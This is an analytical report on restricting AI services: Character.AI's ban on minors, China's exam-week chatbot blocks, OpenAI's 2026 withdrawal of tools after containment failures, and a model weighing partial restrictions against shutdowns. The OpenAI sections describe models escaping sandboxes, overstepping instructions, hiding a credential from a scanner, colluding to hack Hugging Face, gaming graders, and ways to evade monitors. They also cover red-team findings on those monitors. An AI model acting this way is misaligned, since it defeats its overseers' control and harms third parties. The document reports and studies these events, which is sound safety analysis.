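A request doesn't show a user's age or nationality, and Character.AI had long relied on the age that people entered when they signed up. Futurism's *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* describes a test of that system in January 2025. Using accounts with registered ages of 14, 16 and 17, reporters could not open characters from *The Hunger Games* or characters based on celebrities such as Billie Eilish. They could open all of them with an adult account. The block therefore worked on minors who had given their real age, but the reporters noted that a child could claim to be over 18.

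For the 2025 ban, the company added an age estimate based on behaviour, including the kinds of character a person chose to chat with. PiunikaWeb reports that the system immediately moved anyone it predicted was under 18 to the restricted version, and that adults who wanted their access back could send a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company. If Persona could not judge their age, it asked for a government ID, which Character.AI says it never sees.

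Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and that the behavioural check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so one in three restricted users would be an adult. The other 200,000 minors would keep open-ended chat. If wrongly flagged adults can quickly prove their age, the company can keep the check strict without shutting them out for long.

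That remedy was not available to everyone when the ban took effect. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 25 November that only users in the United States could verify their age, and not yet all of them. The system had flagged some adults as minors without offering them an ID check, and the company told them to contact support. Infobae reports that 55% of the app's downloads come from developing economies, so a large share of users probably lived where they could not verify their age.

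Doubts about the checks surfaced within a day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Nobody seems to have repeated Futurism's test on the new system, so how much it leaks is unknown.

### How many users it affected

Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told The New York Times that the platform had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The states' court filing gives a similar share for American accounts, with over 2.1 million of 21 million registered to people who gave an age under 18. Both figures rely on the ages users reported. Futurism had described the users as largely minors but gave no number. If half the users had been minors, the company would have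 withdrawn its main product from 10 million people rather than about 2 million.

By October 2026 the platform had about 12 million active users, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. That is 8 million fewer than Anand's figure, if both counts define an active user the same way. Even if every self-declared minor had left, that would explain at most 2 million of the difference. The rest could include minors who had claimed to be adults and adults who left for other reasons. In September 2025, for example, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney's copyrighted characters.

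The effect on revenue is equally hard to isolate. CCStartup's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) warned that the ban could hurt the company's finances, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. But Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, summarising a Reuters report, lists many other causes, including lawsuits, official investigations, and the cost of staff and computing power. Isolating the ban's effect would require figures for the company's subscription and advertising revenue from minors.

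### Too late, too sudden or too broad

Garcia told an interviewer that the ban came "about three years too late". She doubted that Character.AI had acted out of good citizenship, because she thought a responsible company would not have offered the chatbots to children at all. The lawsuits and regulators' questions support her view that the company was under pressure, but they don't show whether it would have acted without that pressure.

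If a teenager can become as attached to a character as the lawsuits claim, losing it within four weeks might also cause harm. The falling daily limit gave users some time to adjust, and access to old chats may have made the loss easier. But there is no published measure of how the teenagers fared afterwards, so it isn't clear whether the ban reduced harm overall.

Minors may soon lose access even to their old chats. In December 2026 Character.AI announced that a newly formed company had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. The buyer would receive adults' accounts and chat histories but not those of minors, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed court approval, and Character.AI expected it to close around 31 December.

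Other critics consider such bans too broad. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools.

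OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, introduced on 19 August 2026, is closer to what Ambrose wants. According to *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026), it lets teenagers keep chatting but filters out harmful material, such as content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI automatically gives a teen account to registered users it detects as under 18. Filtering keeps far more of the service's value than Character.AI's ban, but it would not be enough if long conversations are harmful in themselves.

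In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers worldwide would lose access to its AI characters until it had a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. They would keep access to its general assistant, so they could still get help with homework. Meta also applied the restriction to people who claimed to be adults but whom its age-detection system classified as minors.

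### China's exam week

About 13.4 million students were due to take the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, from 7 to 10 June 2025. A candidate who smuggled in a phone could photograph a question and have a chatbot answer it. Ding (2025) reports in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs on Monday 9 June but refused to answer questions about test papers, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg. NetEase reports that DeepSeek had similar restrictions.

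Users who asked why learned that the companies wanted to keep the exam fair and that "this function cannot be used during the test period".

Blocking only test papers took away less than suspending photo recognition completely, since people could still ask Qwen or Doubao about a picture of a plant or a menu. But an exam question can look just like homework. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that one student insisted "this is not an exam" and got the same refusal. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) notes that the restrictions also affected some university students. Each of them probably lost little, because the block lasted four days, about 1% of a year, and applied for only part of each day.

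The companies planned to do the same in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) cites a 29 May report by the state broadcaster CCTV that the main AI platforms would block photo recognition and explanations during exam hours from 7 to 10 June. People would still be able to ask about everyday matters. Online homework tools for schoolchildren would also stop answering questions during the exam. These reports appeared before the exam, so they don't show how consistently the companies carried out the plan.

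It isn't entirely clear whether the government ordered the companies to act. According to NetEase, when Red Star News enquired on 26 May 2026, Doubao's customer service said it expected to disable answers to photographed questions but had not yet received a notice. Baidu had not received one either. An employee of iFlytek, another AI company, had no firm news but expected restrictions on every large model. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that online rumours of a ban had prompted the enquiries.

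The companies seem to have been waiting for instructions. In 2025 Doubao also told a user that it was suspending answers "according to the requirements", in UNN's translation. Before the 2026 exam, the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry announced a crackdown on high-tech cheating. An official request is therefore likely, but none of the reports cites a published order, and the companies may have acted partly to avoid one.

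Nobody has published an estimate of how much cheating the suspensions prevented. They may have prevented very little, because exam centres already banned phones, jammed their signals and used AI to detect suspicious behaviour. Some Chinese internet users questioned whether the extra restriction was necessary, while many others argued that hidden smart devices and fast chatbots had made ordinary surveillance inadequate. The companies could count the exam questions they refused, but that would not measure cheating, because some of the questions would have come from parents or teachers outside the exam hall.

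### One company or several at once

Suppose five chatbots can answer a photographed question, and a cheating student has time to try two at random. If only one chatbot refuses, the restriction prevents no cheating, because students who try it first get an answer from the next. If three refuse, 30% of these students get no answer, rising to 60% with four and 100% with five. Each additional company that refuses therefore prevents more cheating than the one before.

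The time a user has to find a substitute matters as much as the number of companies involved. An exam candidate needs the answer before the exam ends, so a substitute that takes an afternoon to find is useless. An accomplice could prepare an open-weight model in advance, but that requires planning. Foreign chatbots were also less of an alternative because OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their services in China. A teenager who misses Character.AI, by contrast, has weeks to look for a replacement, and many general-purpose chatbots can play a character if asked.

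A company also has more to lose when it acts alone. Character.AI described its ban as more conservative than its competitors' policies, and any teenager who left could become a rival's customer without being any safer. In China, the companies that joined the suspension didn't have to worry about losing users to one another. The suspension also had a fixed end, so none of them had to give up the function permanently.

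Koh's proposal to make age checks mandatory would apply similar logic to companion chatbots by requiring competitors to identify minors too. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in the United States and warns that they could produce a patchwork of rules. Unless those rules also covered small companion apps, teenagers could still move to whichever service had the weakest age checks.

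## Taking tools and internet access from OpenAI's own models

In 2026 OpenAI removed internet access and tool use, such as running code, from some models that its staff were training, testing and using inside the company. It did so because the models kept getting past the limits on what they could reach. With Character.AI's age checks and China's exam-week blocks, the worry was that users would get around the restrictions. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other customer products kept running, so the change mainly affected the company's researchers.

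Vetting users would not have helped here, so OpenAI made monitoring a condition for giving the tools back.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI withdrew internally | How the work came back |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Access to a model built for very long tasks | Limited access, with a monitor that reviews whole sessions |
| Late July | Running code and using internet-capable tools in research clusters | A more limited way to run code, then other work case by case |
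| By 18 August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and much work on Astra | As each project met stricter security rules, with monitoring of all Astra tool use |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | On 1 October, with no live internet in frontier training |

### A long-running model loses access and gets it back

OpenAI had designed one internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a computing environment that isolates a program from other systems, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the task's public instructions were to post them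 on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company's existing controls evaluated each action separately, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to better remember its instructions, which it had tended to lose track of during long tasks.

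Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no figure, and it judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, which was harmless partly because the command happened to time out. A replayed model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the test is weak evidence of how much the monitor would catch.

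OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. That same day, its investigators linked models in a different part of the company to a break-in at Hugging Face.

### The July break-in

The models behind the break-in were agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to work together and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name.

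OpenAI had already withheld internet access from these agents when they used it to attack Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July, agents were online again. The main intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

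OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions covered much of its training and internal coding work, but not these tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That helps explain why the same behaviour was not common among customers. But a company that runs very large numbers of agents could still have many breakouts. If a model broke out in 5% of unprotected runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 500 breakouts in every million runs.

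The incident did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of OpenAI's products. For the research model that had driven the attack, the response was close to a full shutdown. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it internally, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*.

OpenAI restricted only some uses of its other frontier models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused any work in its research clusters in which such a model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided project by project what else could resume. It moved safety research to the new, more isolated environments first.

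The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Concern about Astra's hacking abilities was a second reason for these delays. The company said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model from Astra's family used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

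### Monitoring as a condition for using tools

From August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including in everyday research.

The monitoring works in stages, like the classifiers that Anthropic puts around Claude. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and the full sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff from its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

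An hour is fast for people but slow for the agents. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference (running the model) that it monitors. The figure applies only to monitored inference, so if that made up 40% of a research project's computing, the project's total would rise by 8%. The increase also varies a lot between projects. After the first version of its classifiers, Anthropic greatly reduced the computing they use, so OpenAI may be able to reduce its figure too.

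The delays probably cost more. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. The two-week pause and the 11 days in September and October took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, although the two pauses covered different work. Fortune notes that other research and work on customer products continued in August. Customers were still affected indirectly, because OpenAI's new safety requirements slowed its releases, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether.

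OpenAI says the new monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in a different kind of incident.

The monitor also relies on the model's reasoning to show what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves an intention to cheat out of its reasoning. Training can make this worse if the software that scores a model's work can read its reasoning, because the model might learn to write harmless-looking thoughts while behaving as before. OpenAI's guidelines from September therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI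 plans to make training AI models safer*.

### The September incident

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report, the agent's searches failed and it guessed that the question came from a known benchmark. It looked for the answer in the benchmark's files, then began testing its network connection. Through a gap in the controls, it reached another company's public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent it 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about how to get wider web access.

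This incident did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI called it "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But it was the first since the company had strengthened its security, and it contradicted the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to run. The safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

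The monitoring raised an alert, but the response was slow. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August target allowed 30 minutes for that step in the most serious cases.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause applied to OpenAI's research and not to its released products, since the company later described what it had resumed as "internal inference", according to The Tribune.

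### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Models in training can still use browsers, run code and operate applications, but only in what the company calls an "offline world", built from saved web pages. OpenAI had started building this environment before September, and the September agent escaped from it. During the pause, the company mainly strengthened the isolation and ran a large search for remaining weaknesses.

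Teams of agents running on OpenAI's best hacking models carried out that search. They escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to confine them, and found ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had separated. The company had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities giving limited internet access in almost every one of these. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and said the agents had found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

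The restriction seems to hinder researchers little. OpenAI says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model can learn to search or fill in a form using stored pages, but these would work poorly in tests that depend on today's news or on how a live website responds. OpenAI will restore wider access when other safeguards "justify" it, but it did not explain what that would require.

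According to OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), high-compute red-teaming is now part of the safety case for each frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes that no such run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company admits that these documents can't yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did and for automatic pausing of a run that goes wrong, the mechanism that had just failed. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to the models that staff or customers use.

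### What the model still wants, and what it can still write

A model without internet access can't break into another company's servers. Removing the access doesn't change the learned parameters that led the model to try, so it may try again when someone restores the connection or it finds another.

After the September incident, for example, OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, even though its scoring system "already correctly penalised this behaviour". The penalty may have made such attempts rarer, but it evidently hadn't removed the tendency. OpenAI could have fixed the network and continued training, but by abandoning the model it accepted that better containment would not have been enough.

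The Hugging Face attack suggests where the tendency came from. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI also discovered that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It now trains models to report a broken task or stop when they can't complete one, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Unlike removing internet access, which deals with one consequence of the tendency, this training deals with its cause.

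Three incidents at Anthropic show how much a model's own behaviour can matter once containment has failed. Anthropic had told the Claude models involved that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they broke into real companies' systems. According to Campus Technology, an older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer internal model stopped. Three incidents are too few to show that newer models are generally safer, especially since the long-running OpenAI model was more persistent than its predecessors.

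Text is harder to withdraw than tools, because a model that can't write anything is useless. Suppose a model without tools tells a researcher that an experiment keeps failing because its network permissions are too narrow. If the researcher believes this and widens them, the model has regained network access through its advice alone. It could also write a program with a hidden fault for someone else to run. A network filter would not prevent the resulting damage, which could happen even if the model planned neither outcome.

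OpenAI's records show agents influencing one another in this way. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another then posted "GO" with the six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. People may be harder to persuade than an agent in the middle of a task, but the agents had considered trying. One proposed sending a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, raised the ethical problem itself, and asked the others to agree or object. Another agent objected. Even with email blocked, a model can make the same request to an employee reading its answer.

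Human review of alerts is also vulnerable to this. When the monitor pauses a long-running session, the user decides whether the alert was a false alarm, and may rely partly on the model's own account of what it was doing. The safeguard would be stronger if someone with no stake in finishing the task made that decision.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Outsiders have tested part of this monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, looked for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

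METR estimated that OpenAI's internal monitoring system could monitor 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found several vulnerabilities that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions. The findings don't establish that any agent used these vulnerabilities.

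METR wants OpenAI's monitoring to "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). This is the right standard if OpenAI uses monitoring to justify giving tools back, because a monitor that catches careless misbehaviour may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. Catching the September agent required far less, since that agent set off an alert.

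The review covered the system up to and including 21 July, so it doesn't show how well the expanded version works. OpenAI told the two evaluator groups that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators expect more openness next time.

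### A graded response to failed containment

OpenAI presents the pauses as evidence that it is "pacing" its development. Fortune reported that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more sceptical, pointing out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That is hard to accept, because it had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

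There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's view. The company withdrew particular abilities, kept its products running, and restored work in stages as it met new requirements. It kept two models out of use when it no longer trusted them. The July incident ended with intrusions at several companies, while the September incident ended with a few questions to a chatbot. Some of that improvement may be due to the new safeguards, but the September agent was doing a search task rather than a hacking test, so comparing the incidents isn't a fair test of the safeguards.

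The main weakness is timing, because in each case OpenAI acted after a model had got past its containment. Corrections normally follow failures, and the first and third failures did little harm. But in July the company had weeks of warning signs, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and restarted the tests without finding out why agents had been using those weaknesses. A graded response requires someone to recognise a small failure as a reason to act, and OpenAI didn't do that until another company had been hacked. The damage also extended beyond the incidents OpenAI has described in detail. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

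OpenAI now concedes that it should not depend on sandboxing alone, but says it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. Two imperfect layers can still give good protection. If one attempt in 20 got through the network controls and the monitor missed one attempt in ten, only one in 200 would succeed unnoticed. That calculation assumes the two failures are unrelated, but a model skilled enough to defeat the network controls may well be better at avoiding the monitor too.

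The pauses are therefore better evidence that OpenAI can withdraw tools without disrupting its customers than that it can withdraw them before a misaligned model causes harm. To withdraw them in time, it needs an automatic stop that works, because people took two and a half hours in September. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before training resumed and eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe incidents.

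## When a partial restriction beats a full shutdown

OpenAI mostly responded to its 2026 incidents with restrictions and shut down only the models it no longer trusted. The calculation below compares restrictions with shutdowns by combining leakage, value kept and substitutes. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

### The calculation

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
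| V | Value of the service to legitimate users over a given period | 100 |
| H | Harm over the same period if nobody restricts the service | Varies |
| b | Share of harmful use that the restriction blocks | 0.95 |
| s | Share of blocked malicious users who find an equal substitute | 0.25 |
| c | Share of legitimate use that the restriction interrupts | 0.05 |
| f | Share of the interrupted work's value that a fallback preserves | 0.8 |

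A partial restriction blocks a share b of the harmful use, but a share s of the people it blocks do the same damage with another tool. If the harmful use does total harm H, the restriction prevents H × b × (1 − s) of it. The restriction also interrupts a share c of the legitimate use, which has total value V. The fallback preserves a share f of the interrupted value, so the lost value is V × c × (1 − f).

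A full shutdown blocks all harmful use of the service. It prevents H × (1 − s) and costs V. Compared with the partial restriction, it prevents more harm but also destroys more value, and it is better only when

H × (1 − b) × (1 − s) > V × [1 − c × (1 − f)]

Here 1 − b is the leakage, and the expression in square brackets is the value kept. A shutdown is justified when the value kept is less than the harm that leaks through and would not have happened anyway with another tool.

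In the example, the partial restriction loses 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 of the service's value, and a shutdown loses the other 99. The shutdown stops the remaining 5% of harmful use, but a quarter of those users go elsewhere, so it prevents only another 3.75% of H. This outweighs the additional lost value only if H is more than 2,640, or about 26 times the value of the service.

The partial restriction is worth using at much lower values of H. It prevents about 71% of H at a cost of 1, so it beats doing nothing once H exceeds 1.4. If a shutdown were the only option, it would be worth using once H exceeded 133. When H is between 133 and 2,640, a developer without a partial restriction ready has good reason to shut down a service that a restriction could have kept running.

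### Leakage and substitutes

The next table sets H at 1,000 and changes b and s. The middle columns give the harm prevented minus the cost.

| Case | Partial restriction | Full shutdown | Shutdown wins if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (b = 0.95, s = 0.25) | 711.5 | 650 | 2,640 |
| More leakage (b = 0.80, s = 0.25) | 599 | 650 | 660 |
| More substitutes (b = 0.95, s = 0.75) | 236.5 | 150 | 7,920 |
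| Substitutes for almost everyone (b = 0.95, s = 0.95) | 46.5 | −50 | 39,600 |

Leakage weakens only the partial restriction, while substitutes reduce, by the same proportion, the harm that each measure prevents. The shutdown still does 100 units of harm, so it does more harm than it prevents when almost everyone has a substitute. A restriction that does little harm may still be worthwhile in that case.

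A developer can avoid shutting a service down by closing a route that a partial block left open. In the invented Grok example, blocking only the public account let 62% of abusive requests through, so b was 0.38. With everything else as in the original example, a shutdown would be the better choice once H exceeded about 213. Covering every route would raise b to 0.95 and the threshold to 2,640.

The formula counts all of V as lost in a shutdown, but legitimate users can find substitutes too. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. It then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies as GLM-5.2. If legitimate users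 could recover half of the value lost under either measure this way, the threshold in the original example would fall to 1,320.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of them and 0.05% of the harmless ones. That 0.05% is about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged. In a million requests, the classifier would block 9.5 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks would be harmless.

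Harmful requests are so rare that mistakes can make up a large share of a classifier's blocks. If 10,000 requests in a million were harmful, the same classifier would stop 9,500 of them and 495 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its blocks would be mistakes.

The classifier interrupts only one legitimate request in 2,000, even though 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. With V at 100 and no fallback, the loss would be 0.05. The mistakes matter much more if the developer treats a block as proof of guilt and closes the account. If every request came from a different person, this would shut out more than 50 innocent users for every guilty one.

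A second check can reduce false alarms. If it confirmed 95% of the harmful requests and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about nine harmful and five harmless requests would still be flagged. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes.

### How soon substitutes arrive

Nobody has measured s directly. The best available evidence is the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match what closed models could already do.

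The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher.

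Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it notes that people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, which may make open-weight models perform worse than they should.

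*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a newer comparison, gives a similar range, with several leading open-weight models two to six months behind when they came out. On 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber abilities alone in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

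AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the tests used only a few simulated networks with no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It cautions against applying the result to other abilities, so the estimate doesn't show how soon someone blocked by Anthropic's biology classifiers could find an equal substitute.

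An average lag can also hide sudden changes. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Moonshot's new model failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. This counts against Uren's argument a month earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that open-weight models had already caught up enough to make the dispute over Anthropic's restricted model irrelevant.

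Anthropic had been restricting Claude Mythos Preview only since April when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous.

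Epoch's estimate is more cautious. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of cyber benchmarks. Familiarity with test material may also inflate scores. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the comparison.

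The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because their developers have less access to advanced chips and companies with closed models have strengthened their defences against distillation.

A lag gives a rough estimate of s. Suppose a developer restricts a model from the day of its release, no substitute exists until an open-weight model catches up, and 90% of blocked users then switch. Over the first year, s would average 0.6 with a four-month lag and 0.375 with a seven-month lag. If b is 0.95, the restriction would prevent 38% of the year's harm with the four-month lag and 59% with the seven-month lag.

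Some users would have to wait longer, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year. Other users may not need an equal substitute. The same page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each.

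Uren's argument is stronger now than it was in June, but a temporary restriction can still do lasting good if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while they had Mythos Preview and most attackers had nothing similar. Attackers with GLM-5.3 can no longer use the flaws that the partners fixed in that time against updated systems.

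### Where the calculation fails

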